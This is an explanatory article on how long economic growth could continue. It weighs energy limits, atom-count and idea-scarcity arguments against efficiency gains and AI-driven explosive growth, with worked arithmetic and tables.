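# How long economic growth could last: efficiency gains, energy capture and interstellar expansion

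## Growth rates, energy scales and the arithmetic of long-run growth

Economic growth is an increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. In industrial countries it has been steady enough for about two centuries that governments, pension funds and mortgage lenders now plan on it continuing. Physicists, economists and writers on the far future disagree about whether it could continue for thousands of years. Some point to hard limits on the energy that a civilisation can collect, first on Earth, then around the Sun, then among the stars. Others reply that people still use energy very wastefully, above all in computing, and that output could rise a great deal after energy use had levelled off.

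In this debate, "output" means real output, the value of everything an economy produces in a year after removing the effect of rising prices. If all wages and prices double and nobody makes anything more, real output stays the same. The usual measure for one country is gross domestic product (GDP), and the sum over all countries is gross world product. Some authors discuss total output and others output per person; the growth rates of the two differ because of population growth. The measure is less reliable over long periods. Nobody in 1900 could buy antibiotics at any price, so a claim that people are now ten times richer than in 1900 depends partly on conventions for valuing new goods.

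### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. The yearly additions keep getting larger, because the percentage applies to a larger total each time. With a growth rate g, output after t years is

Y(t) = Y(0) × (1 + g)ᵗ

and the time it takes to grow by a factor M is ln M ÷ ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. Putting M = 2 gives the doubling time. Putting M = 10 gives the time for one order of magnitude, which is another name for a factor of ten.

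| Growth per year | Doubling time | Years per order of magnitude | Increase over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 231 | 2.7-fold |
| 2% | 35 years | 116 | 7-fold |
| 3% | 23 years | 78 | 19-fold |
| 10% | 7 years | 24 | 14,000-fold |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 9 | 250 billion-fold |

Orders of magnitude are convenient for describing growth over long spans because they add, whereas growth factors have to be multiplied. A millionfold increase is six orders of magnitude and takes about 700 years at 2% a year, or 53 years at 30%. A thousand years of growth at 2% comes to 8.6 orders of magnitude, or roughly a 400-million-fold increase, and ten thousand years comes to 86 orders of magnitude.

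Because the formula contains a logarithm, doubling a resource ceiling delays the date of reaching it by a fixed number of years at any given growth rate. At 2% a year the delay is 35 years, but halving the growth rate doubles the whole wait. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives the time to reach a ceiling as k/r, where r is the growth rate and k is the logarithm of the ratio of the ceiling to present use. (Here r compounds continuously, which makes almost no difference at low rates.) Even enormous ceilings have modest values of k, so errors in estimating a resource usually change the date less than errors in guessing the growth rate.

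Sustained growth of 2% a year in income per person is very recent. If income had grown at that rate since 1500, the average income then would have been about one 33,000th of today's, which is too little to live on. Even if that growth had started in 1700, the average income then would have been less than one 600th of today's, still far too little. Sustained growth at this pace must therefore have begun later, and earlier growth must have been much slower. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of economic models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) show that output per person in the United States has grown at a nearly constant rate since 1820, while the world's growth rate has risen since 1500 as one country after another industrialised. They conclude that near-constant growth "is not a fact of nature". The last two centuries are therefore poor evidence either that 2% growth will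 continue or that faster growth is impossible. The 30% growth rate in the table is about ten times the present rate for the world economy. Trammell and Korinek cite an assessment by Erdil and Besiroglu that gives roughly even odds to at least a tenfold acceleration if developers build AI able to do all cognitive work this century.

### Energy scales

The unit of energy is the joule, about the energy needed to lift a small apple one metre. Power is energy per unit of time, and one watt is one joule per second. World energy statistics are given in exajoules (EJ), each equal to 10¹⁸ joules.

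Nachtrieb and Smith start from a world energy use of 633 EJ a year, which is a steady 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts). That is some 2,500 watts per person, roughly the power of an electric kettle running continuously. *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives almost the same figure for 2023, 634 EJ, and 655 EJ for 2025, which is closer to 21 terawatts. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) uses a narrower count and gives just over 600 EJ for 2025. The difference is trivial on the scales of this debate, because growth of 2% a year would raise energy use from 600 to 655 EJ in less than five years.

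Sunlight is a natural yardstick for how far energy use could grow. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, that is almost 5.5 million EJ a year, nearly 9,000 times their baseline for world energy use and about 8,400 times the 2025 figure. The Sun's total output is about 20 trillion times world energy use.

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed classifying civilisations by how much power they use. A Type I civilisation uses the energy available on its home planet, which later writers commonly equate with the sunlight the planet intercepts. By that definition, humanity's power use is almost four orders of magnitude below Type I. A Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation uses that of its galaxy.

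| Level | Power in watts | Multiple of a 633 EJ baseline | Years away at 2% growth | Years away at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts (Type I) | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,600 | 460 | 35 |
| Whole output of the Sun (Type II) | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1,540 | 117 |

The years come from the growth formula and are not forecasts. They assume that energy use itself keeps rising at the stated rate and that the collectors capture all the available energy. Kardashev made the same calculation in 1964 with growth of 1% a year and found that Type II was 3,200 years away. Engineering and physics complicate both rows, because all used energy ends as waste heat, which Earth must radiate into space, and capturing the Sun's full output would take a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of collectors orbiting it.

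The formula gives an impossible date for Type III. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy extends growth of 2.3% a year beyond the Sun's total output and finds that energy use would match the output of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars only 1,100 years later. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so at some point after energy use passes the Sun's output, the speed of travel must limit how fast it can grow.

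### Output as a product of three factors

None of this yet says anything about the economy, because output and energy use are different quantities. What connects them is the use that people make of energy. A joule of fuel or sunlight yields some amount of useful work, such as moving a car, lighting a room or running a calculation, and people place some value on the result. So:

output = energy captured × useful work or computation per joule × value per unit of that work

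The units in the equation are consistent, since joules and units of work cancel to leave money per year. Because the equation is true by definition, it can't be used to predict what will happen, but anyone who predicts further growth has to explain which factor will rise.

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. This is exact for continuous compounding and very close for small yearly percentages, but at 30% a year it is safer to add orders of magnitude. Murphy uses a shorter version with two terms, in which gross world product grows at the rate of energy use plus the rate at which energy intensity (the energy an economy uses per dollar of output) falls. Murphy puts the two terms at roughly 2% and 1% a year, which gives 3% growth. A fall in intensity combines the second and third factors, since it can come from a better electric motor or from households spending more on music lessons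 and less on steel.

The Energy Institute's long-run figures make a convenient example. Over the past 75 years world energy demand rose six-fold and the world economy 14-fold, so output per joule rose by 14 ÷ 6, or about 2.3 times. Converted to yearly rates:

- energy captured: 2.4%
- output per joule: 1.1%
- total output: 3.5%

About two-thirds of the growth came from using more energy. The figures do not divide the remaining 1.1 percentage points between useful work per joule and value per unit of work, so this example assumes 0.6 points for the first and 0.5 for the second. If energy use stops growing while the other two factors keep rising at these rates, growth falls from 3.5% to 1.1%, and the doubling time rises from 20 years to about 60. If useful work per joule then reaches a limit too, growth falls to 0.5% and output takes almost 140 years to double. If no factor declines, growth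 ends only when value per unit of work also stops rising. A decline in one factor could end growth sooner by cancelling gains in another.

The mix of energy growth and efficiency gains also changes over time. According to the IEA, world GDP grew by 3.1% in 2025 and energy demand by 1.3%, while energy intensity improved by nearly 2%, so higher output per joule contributed more to growth than extra energy did. One year is weak evidence of a trend, though, and between 2019 and 2024 intensity improved by only about 1.3% a year on average.

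How far the middle factor could rise depends largely on what counts as useful work. According to the Energy Institute, only a third of the world's energy supply currently ends up as useful energy, such as motion, light or heat for industry. If useful work means energy of that kind, perfect conversion would roughly triple it, as would about 55 years of growth at 2%. If it means computation, the unit is an operation, and the minimum energy per operation (the Landauer limit, for computers that erase bits) is far below what present chips use. The factor therefore has much more room to rise if the future economy is mostly computing than if it is mostly motors and furnaces.

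Adding growth rates together can hide how the factors affect one another. As calculations get cheaper, people run them for less important purposes, so the average value of a calculation tends to fall. A millionfold gain in operations per joule therefore need not make anyone a million times richer. Trammell and Korinek describe a related problem in production. When an economy needs several inputs that cannot easily replace one another, output eventually grows only as fast as the slowest-growing input. Economists call this the Baumol condition, after William Baumol, who studied how sectors with slow productivity growth, such as live entertainment, take a rising share of spending.

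### Four views of how growth ends

Most of the disagreement about long-run growth concerns which of these factors stops first, and how soon.

Murphy and others argue that economic growth is limited because energy use must level off within a few centuries at most, little room remains to improve efficiency, and an economy that still needs food, energy and materials cannot grow much further on services alone.

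A second view is that growth slows well before it nears any physical limit, because new ideas become harder to find and the number of people looking for them stops growing.

A third view is that efficiency extends growth, because useful work per joule and the value people get from that work could rise by many orders of magnitude, especially in computing, long after energy use has flattened.

On the fourth view, automated factories would build more automated factories, and growth would far outpace anything in the historical record before ending when civilisation reached an energy ceiling.

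## The case that growth must slow: physical limits and scarcer ideas

People who expect growth to slow give two unrelated arguments. The first is that there are too few atoms within reach to sustain growth at its present rate for thousands of years. The second, from economics, is that new ideas are becoming scarcer, which would slow growth much sooner.

### Growth measured against atoms

In *Limits to growth*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson starts with ten billion people and a world economy that doubles every 15 years. Over ten thousand years, it would double 667 times, multiplying output by about 10²⁰⁰. The solar system has about 10⁵⁷ atoms and the galaxy about 10⁷⁰. Each atom in the galaxy would therefore have to support 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's living standard, or one person living 10¹⁴⁰ times better. The arithmetic is correct (10¹⁰ people × 10²⁰⁰ ÷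 10⁷⁰ atoms), but doubling every 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, well above the 3.1% of 2025.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a lower growth rate of 2% a year in the 2021 essay *This Can't Go On*. Over 8,200 years, that rate would multiply output by 3 × 10⁷⁰, which is several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. This arithmetic is also correct. Karnofsky estimates the number of atoms by dividing a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom. This overcounts the atoms available, since much of the mass is dark matter and nobody could reach the whole galaxy in 8,200 years. But if the count were a thousand times too high, the economy would reach the same output per atom only 350 years earlier.

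Here is what happens at other growth rates, with Hanson's figures for population and atoms.

| Growth per year for 10,000 years | Output multiplies by | People at today's living standard per atom |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7% (Hanson) | 10²⁰⁰ | 10¹⁴⁰ |
| 3.1% (world economy in 2025) | 10¹³³ | 10⁷³ |
| 2% | 10⁸⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1% | 10⁴³ | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 0.1% | 22,000 | 10⁻⁵⁶ |

At 1% growth instead of 2%, each person's share after 10,000 years is about 10¹⁷ atoms, a speck far lighter than a grain of sand. Whether that could support a present-day standard of living is an open question, but it is much less outlandish than supporting 10²⁶ people on one atom. Hanson also calculated that an economy doubling only once a century would have 10²⁹⁵⁰ people per atom after a million years, so even slow exponential growth fails if it continues for long enough.

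### What ties value to atoms

Physics limits how many atoms people could reach. The argument that growth must slow also depends on a limit to how much value each atom can support, and critics reject this second premise. GDP adds up prices, and prices do not follow the quantity of matter. A famous painting sells for far more than a bad copy with about as many atoms.

Hanson's numbers were a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, who asked on the blog Econlib (2009) why growth could not continue forever in virtual reality. "Economics is about value, not matter," Caplan wrote. If people accept vivid simulated goods as substitutes for real ones, a shortage of atoms need not stop them from having what they want, and few would care whether the simulation was accurate at the microscopic level.

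Hanson answered by asking how good life would have to be on an income 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence. He considers someone who lives at subsistence now and whose satisfaction rises with the square root of income, so that four times the income brings twice the satisfaction. If this person could choose between a guaranteed rise to today's average income, which is 20 times subsistence, and a roll of 69 ten-sided dice that would give them the 10¹⁴⁰-fold income only if every die showed a one, the dice would be the better choice. Hanson thinks no human experience could be worth such a gamble, and concludes that virtual reality will not supply living standards that high.

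This result depends heavily on the square-root assumption. Economists often assume instead that satisfaction follows the logarithm of income, so that each doubling adds the same amount. The person would then roll two dice but not three, because the improvement from the 10¹⁴⁰-fold life is only about 108 times the improvement from moving up to today's average. It is easy to imagine someone taking a 1-in-100 chance of paradise, so Hanson's gamble counts against such living standards only if satisfaction keeps rising fairly steeply with income.

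Caplan pushed the point further in Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009). He imagined a universe containing only one person and a virtual reality machine in which whatever the person thought came true, and asked why we shouldn't call that standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson asked whether this person, starting from an ordinary life, would give up half their income for an arbitrarily small chance of playing god. Anyone who would refuse once the chance was small enough does not value the experience infinitely. Jordan Amdahl, one of Caplan's readers, objected that people would satisfy their most important wishes first, so each later wish would add less, and an endless series of shrinking amounts can have a finite total, as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1. Another reader, Norman, sided against Hanson and saw no reason why material inputs must limit technology.

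In a follow-up essay, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky (2021) tried to be as generous as possible to the critics. He assumed that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as a year of today's world output, that a "perfect year" consisted entirely of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy was a person living one. Output would then be about 3 × 10⁷⁷ times today's, a level that 2% growth would reach in roughly 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he counted ten times too many seconds in a year.) Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those people's years to be worth 20 billion times as much as a perfect year.

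The Progress Forum essay *This can go on pt 2 against intuitions about crazy growth* objects to inferring how good people's lives are from how much they produce. Output per person is more than twice as high in the United States as in Greece, and some 50 times higher than it was in the Roman Empire. Yet hardly any Greeks would play Russian roulette with half the chambers loaded to move to America, and hardly any Americans would accept a 50-in-51 chance of death to avoid living in ancient Rome. These examples count against treating output as a direct measure of happiness. But Karnofsky had stipulated that growth means growth in whatever makes output valuable. Without that stipulation, GDP could keep rising while becoming a worse and worse measure of how well people lived.

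Some critics think atoms are the wrong thing to count. Unenumerated's *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009), a blog post, looked for more "room at the bottom" than Hanson's count allows. The Progress Forum essay points out that a single hydrogen atom could in theory hold 4 million bits of information. But at 2% growth, the economy would expand by a factor of 4 million in less than 800 years. The Bekenstein bound also limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. For the Milky Way, the limit is roughly 10¹⁰⁷ bits. Even if today's whole economy amounted to one bit, 2% growth would reach that limit in about 12,400 years, so counting bits instead of atoms adds about 4,000 years.

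If value depended on the number of possible arrangements of matter, the argument that the number of atoms limits growth would lose most of its force. A Go board has only 361 points, yet it allows more legal positions than the visible universe has atoms. The philosopher Magnus Vinding answers this objection in a 2022 revision of *The future of growth* (2017), an essay first written for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He argues that people pay for the actual state of things. They buy a music file for the song on it, and the other songs that the same bits could have stored are worth nothing to them. The number of ways to arrange the galaxy's atoms will also be the same in ten thousand years as it is today, so it is an odd measure of growth.

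The reply is persuasive about possible arrangements, but it does not show how valuable the best actual arrangement could be. Value can keep growing on a fixed stock of matter only if food, energy and materials shrink to almost no share of total spending, which Murphy argues cannot happen.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

Nobody in this dispute gives a reason to expect 2% growth for 10,000 years, which would require each atom to support 10¹⁶ times today's world economy. The conclusion that such growth cannot last follows only if value per atom has a ceiling below that level, and Karnofsky concedes that the argument "was never meant to be a mathematical proof". Still, it is very hard to see how the ceiling could be that high.

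The atoms argument barely constrains where growth stops. It is equally consistent with a ceiling of a thousand times today's output and one of 10⁶⁰ times. At 2% growth a year, the economy would reach the higher ceiling more than 6,600 years after the lower one.

Karnofsky describes three ways in which the present pattern could end:

- **Stagnation:** growth slows until the economy settles near some maximum size.
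- **Explosion:** growth speeds up, perhaps because people learn to copy minds or build AI that can replace them, and the economy then runs into its limits much sooner. An economy that doubled every year would use up all 70 orders of magnitude in about 235 years.
- **Collapse:** a catastrophe ends civilisation, or sets it back so far that it never recovers today's growth.

Karnofsky does not think stagnation is the likeliest of the three scenarios, because growth has sped up over the whole of history. The present is unusual in all three. If the economy can grow at today's pace for only about 82 more centuries, this century will be among the 80 or so fastest-growing there will ever be, leaving aside long declines followed by recoveries.

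The Progress Forum essay proposes a fourth future, "simmer", in which growth slows over the coming millennia but remains significant. This differs from stagnation partly in degree. Growth of 0.1% a year would feel like stagnation to people living through it, but over 10,000 years it would make the economy 22,000 times larger.

### Why ideas need ever more researchers

Economists who expect growth to slow within decades or centuries usually have a different reason. In most modern growth theory, living standards rise because people discover new ideas, such as a better seed or a cheaper way to make steel. Unlike most goods, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. In slides for *The End of Economic Growth?* (2021), the economist Charles Jones contrasts a barrel of oil, which only one person can use, with the invention of the mRNA vaccine for COVID-19, which everyone can use. Each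 idea therefore remains fully available to everyone as the population grows, and a larger population has more people to find new ones.

Discovery gets harder as knowledge accumulates, though. A common way to write this down is

g = c × R^λ ÷ A^φ

Here A is the level of productivity that existing ideas make possible, g is its growth rate, R is the amount of research, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below one because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find: the larger it is, the more an increase in A slows further progress. For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate, which gives

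g = (λ ÷ φ) × growth rate of research

So steady growth requires research to keep growing exponentially. Countries can achieve that for a while by moving people from other jobs into research, until most people who could do research are doing it. After that, the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population. Economists call models with this feature "semi-endogenous" because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model usually takes as given.

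The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which splits growth into the effective number of researchers and research productivity, the growth that each researcher produces. Its clearest case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The doubling looked steady for decades, but sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of the study as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues also found research effort rising and productivity falling across the industries, products and firms they examined. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, compares their results with evidence from other papers and broadly agrees.

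Research effort across the whole economy has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, according to a draft study covered in The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). That is an increase of about 5.3% a year. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes a value of about 0.32 for λ ÷ φ in the United States from the same study, and multiplying this by 5.3% gives productivity growth of 1.7% a year. At that rate of increase in research, a workforce that began with 1% researchers and did not grow would consist entirely of researchers within 90 years.

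None of this means that growth has to end while research can still expand. The essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* makes this point. Rising research effort has long offset falling research productivity, and continued growth depends on whether that effort can keep rising.

Earlier in history, more ideas raised output, more output fed a larger population, and the larger population had more ideas. Open Philanthropy argues in a report on explosive growth that this loop explains why growth accelerated over thousands of years. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, and growth has not accelerated since about 1900.

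Under the formula, if the number of researchers becomes fixed for good when productivity is rising by 1% a year, productivity keeps rising, but ever more slowly. With λ at 1 and φ at 3.1, in line with the American estimate, the first doubling takes about 250 years, the second another 2,150 and the third nearly 19,000. An eightfold rise therefore takes longer than all of recorded history, even though the formula includes no physical limit such as the number of atoms in the galaxy.

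A shrinking population would be worse. Women in high-income countries already have fewer than two children on average, and *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) considers what standard models imply if world population eventually declines. In these models, living standards level off because a shrinking population can do only a limited amount of further research. If the number of researchers in the example above fell by 1% a year, productivity would end up only 57% higher than it started. Jones writes that living standards "stagnate for a population that vanishes", and even a well-run society can be trapped in this outcome if it delays adopting good policies.

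Jones has also estimated that about 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in the United States since the 1950s came from sources that cannot last, according to For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*. Rising education is one example, since people cannot spend ever longer at school. If those sources ended and nothing replaced them, growth would drop to about 0.3% a year, and the doubling time would rise from 35 years to more than 200. Jones sees AI as one possible replacement. Another is talented people who never had the chance to do research, especially women and people in China and India.

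These forecasts rely on a formula whose exponents come from one period and mostly one country, and they could fail if people start having more children again. But the economic argument needs no assumption about how much value an atom can hold, and it applies over a timescale short enough for people to check it.

### Vinding's case for near-zero growth

Vinding combines the two arguments and adds evidence that the slowdown has already begun. World growth peaked at about 6% a year around 1965. The economy has since doubled three times, while growth has fallen to about half its peak rate. Earlier in history, three doublings had led to faster growth, apart from rare fluctuations. In the original 2017 essay's rough model, the decline mirrors the earlier rise, with growth falling to 1.8% by 2037, 1% by 2082, 0.5% by 2162 and 0.13% by 2992. The economy would still be 32 times as large in 2992 as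 in 2012, because it would keep adding nearly $3 trillion a year (in 1990 dollars), a steady amount on a growing base.

Vinding made only modest claims for the mirror-image model, and the 2022 revision leaves out the table. No mechanism makes growth rates symmetrical, and the fit to past data was loose even in 2017. Semi-endogenous theory does offer an explanation for the peak. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth stopped accelerating in the mid-twentieth century as population growth slowed in middle- and high-income countries. If slower population growth caused the peak, growth rates should keep falling for as long as the supply of researchers depends on the number of people.

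Vinding also cites physical limits on computing. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the computers of his day were about 40 orders of magnitude below the theoretical maximum for a one-kilogram machine. If computing power doubled every two years, it would reach that maximum in about 250 years. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman allowed for expansion into space at the speed of light and still found that Moore's law could last no more than 600 years.

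In a later essay about the nearer future, *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding (2021) points out that most long-range economic forecasts show declining growth, that Moore's law is coming to an end, and that the world's 500 fastest supercomputers have improved more slowly since the early 2010s. Many machines also cannot become much more efficient. Electric motors and pumps are already about 90% efficient and the best solar panels more than 40%, so none of them can become ten times more efficient. Supporters of a growth explosion had pointed to the rapid rise in the computing power used for the largest AI training runs between 2012 and 2018. Vinding replied that the rise seemed to have stopped, but it continued, and the largest runs have since grown by orders of magnitude. The argument about motors still holds, but it does not apply to computing, because present chips are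 far less efficient than physics allows.

### Whether AI could supply the researchers

If growth slows because the world runs short of researchers, AI that can do research would remove the cause. People can turn this year's profits into more computers next year, but not into more adult workers. In Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis, once AI can do the work of people, extra output buys more AI workers, who produce more output and find more ideas. Population growth used to create a similar loop, in which extra output supported more people, who in turn produced more and found more ideas.

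Whether growth then accelerates depends on two numbers. One is λ ÷ φ, the return to research. The other, β, measures how output responds to more physical inputs, AI workers included: if β is 1, doubling them all doubles output. Growth accelerates whenever

λ ÷ φ + β > 1

With λ ÷ φ at 0.32, growth speeds up if β exceeds 0.68. Duplicating every factory, worker and computer should double output, which would make β equal to 1. So growth would still speed up even if ideas got harder to find as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimate.

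The argument's weak point is its assumption that every input can be doubled, because investment may not be able to double land and energy. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people could build on about 100 times as much land as they do now and that energy use could grow about a thousandfold on Earth. A hundredfold expansion would allow about 18 years of growth at 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth. They judge it "unlikely" that such bottlenecks would prevent growth from reaching that rate, and "very unlikely" that the increasing difficulty of research would. They are less sure how long the acceleration would last, and allow that it might end before growth reached 30%.

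They also rate fundamental physical limits "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth this century. They estimate that computers on Earth could in principle run 10¹⁷ virtual workers, about ten million times the present population. If each worker also used as much energy as a person does today, sunlight could still support a thousand to ten thousand times the present population.

This is compatible with Hanson's and Karnofsky's arguments, because physical limits too distant to prevent a growth explosion could still end it within a lifetime. At 30% a year, the economy would grow by a factor of ten thousand in 35 years and ten million in about 61.

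Vinding doubts that AI researchers would have such a dramatic effect. Companies already use their best machines to design better ones, as Intel does with chips, and this has produced steady growth without an explosion. Even with a million times as many agents writing software, hardware production and energy would soon hold them back. The philosopher David Thorstad likewise argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that forecasts of runaway self-improvement rest on implausible assumptions about growth. The Intel comparison is weaker than it looks, because people still do essential parts of the work there, and the number of engineers cannot double every year. The worry about hardware and energy is more serious. It implies that β might be well below 1, and nobody has measured β for an economy where machines do nearly all the work.

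### Naudé's dates for the end

*The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026), by Wim Naudé, an economist at RWTH Aachen University, goes much further than the other arguments for a slowdown. Naudé compares growth since 1700 to a tumour and suggests that the Industrial Revolution may be a trap that destroys civilisations soon after they begin to grow exponentially. The paper gives several dates for when growth or humanity might end.

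The doomsday argument treats each person as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. A random draw has an even chance of falling in the second half of the sequence. About 117 billion people have been born so far, so there is an even chance that no more than another 117 billion will follow. At the present rate of 134 million a year, those births would take 873 years. The date is sensitive to birth rates, and Naudé finds that if population fell to 2.9 billion by 2200, the date would move about 3,500 years into the future. Critics also dispute the random draw. Naudé cites the physicist Ken Olum, who argues that a person is more likely to exist if their species lasts a long time, which would push the estimated date later. The calculation estimates when births will end, and economic growth could stop long before then.

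A related method assumes that the present is a random moment in the life of industrial civilisation. With a start date of 1700, 326 years ago, this gives a 95% chance that between 8 and 12,700 years remain, a range compatible with nearly every view in the debate.

Naudé's belief that humanity is already in its final phase rests partly on the claim that the Industrial Revolution required at least six improbable steps. A model with six steps predicts that output before 1700 rose with the sixth power of time, but the historical estimates gave an exponent of 0.6. Naudé then recalculated the historical output figures to fit an exponent of six, which assumes what the data should be used to test.

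The thermodynamic dates are better supported, since they follow Murphy's energy timetable. If energy use keeps rising by 2.3% a year, waste heat would boil the oceans in about 400 years, and Earth would become unliveable well before that. Naudé calculates that the oceans would boil in 26 years if artificial superintelligence raised economic growth to 35% a year. However, he multiplies 0.35 by 0.9 to get the growth rate of energy use and mistakenly writes the result as 0.35 instead of 0.315. The correct rate gives 30 years.

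The 0.9 figure is a more serious problem. Naudé describes it as the correlation between economic and energy growth, but a correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, and the calculation requires the percentage by which energy use rises for each 1% of economic growth. Over the past 75 years that percentage has been about 0.7%, which would put the date at 39 years. In 2025 it was about 0.4%, which would put the date at 64 years. All of these dates depend on the ratio staying fixed through growth of 35% a year and on people continuing to use the energy on Earth.

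## The case that efficiency gains could extend growth for a long time

In Murphy's timetable for waste heat, which Naudé borrows, energy use rises with the economy. People who expect efficiency to extend growth doubt that the two must rise together, mainly because of computing. Chips are still far from the Landauer limit, and AI software needs far more computation to learn than a person does. A civilisation could spend many centuries closing those gaps after its energy use levelled off. If computers by then supplied most of what people wanted (designs, medical advice, entertainment, scientific research), output could keep rising the whole time.

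The fullest attempt to measure the remaining room for efficiency gains is Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a short paper that the research group calls a "rough research note". The paper measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software, so a program that needs half as many operations counts as a doubling. Forethought considers only how far technology could go, leaving out regulation and other human constraints.

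| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI software | 12 | 12 |
| More efficient chips | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, powered from Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, powered by the Sun's whole output | 9 | 32 |

Present chip technology could supply about two of the six orders of magnitude in the second line. The other four would require chips close to the Landauer limit, and reversible computing might go beyond it. For the third line, Forethought multiplies two possible increases. AI chips' share of the world's electricity, which was 0.1–0.3% at the time, could rise about 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold. The product is 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to five. Collecting all the Sun's light would add another factor of a billion.

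Only the first two lines, which total 18 of the 32 orders of magnitude, are efficiency gains. The other 14 come from running more chips on more power. Someone who thinks energy use will soon level off can therefore accept at most 18, plus whatever can come from diverting electricity to AI from other users.

### Where the twelve orders of software come from

Forethought first estimated how much computation a person needs to learn. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, then 30 years of life, about a billion seconds, come to 10²⁴ operations. Forethought compared this with the training of GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released. It assumed that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2, which implied a training run of 10²⁹ operations. If GPT-6 then did as much useful thinking per operation as a brain, its training would have been 100,000 times less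 efficient than a human upbringing, which would leave room for better software to improve training efficiency by at least that factor.

Human learning is unlikely to be as efficient as possible, so Forethought adds a further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. This range comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), which lists seven ways an AI could learn more efficiently than a person.

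| Possible improvement on human learning | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from much more data | 10× | 100,000× |
| Studying only relevant material, all day | 3× | 10× |
| Better teaching material | 3× | 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3× | 100× |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3× | 10× |
| Better learning rules than evolution found | 3× | 30× |
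| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3× | 10× |
| All seven multiplied | about 10⁴ | about 10¹⁴ |

Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range from 14 orders of magnitude to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the original 5 to the new range of 4 to 10 gives 9 to 15, and Forethought takes the midpoint, 12.

The largest entry, learning from more data, is also among the least certain. According to a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, language models learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of data per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, which play a similar role to parameters, but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years if one counts a piece per second. By that count, it gets about two million times less data than the rule recommends. But the eyes alone deliver far more than one piece per second, and nobody knows whether brains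 follow the same rule. Without this entry, the full range would be 3 to 9 orders of magnitude instead of 4 to 14. The last entry is also questionable, because it concerns how well a team of AIs works together, which has little to do with how efficiently any one of them learns.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the list involves "a fair amount of guesswork" and that gains this large would exceed anything on record. The best example they found was a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model to match GPT-2.

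The 4 to 10 orders of magnitude describe how much more capable an AI could become on the same training compute. Davidson and Houlden think there could be much less room to reduce the compute needed for an equally capable AI, because every task needs some minimum amount of computation. For example, nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation that GPT-4 uses to produce a single word. Most of the potential software gains are therefore in better thinking for the same energy, and their economic value depends on how much people value better thinking.

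### Checking the figure against GPT-6

The assumption about GPT-6 was too high. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation, but did not do so for GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI found that new methods of training a model to reason, applied after the main training run, could replace about nine-tenths of that run's compute.

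GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview cited in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* that its training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. That is far too few for a run of 10²⁹ operations. Chips of that generation can do at most about 10¹⁶ low-precision operations a second, so 100,000 of them would need about three years at full utilization. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that the largest models of mid-2026 were trained with about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, and forecasts no run above 10²⁹ until 2031. Grok 4's training run, the largest for which Epoch AI gives a figure, used about 5 × 10²⁶.

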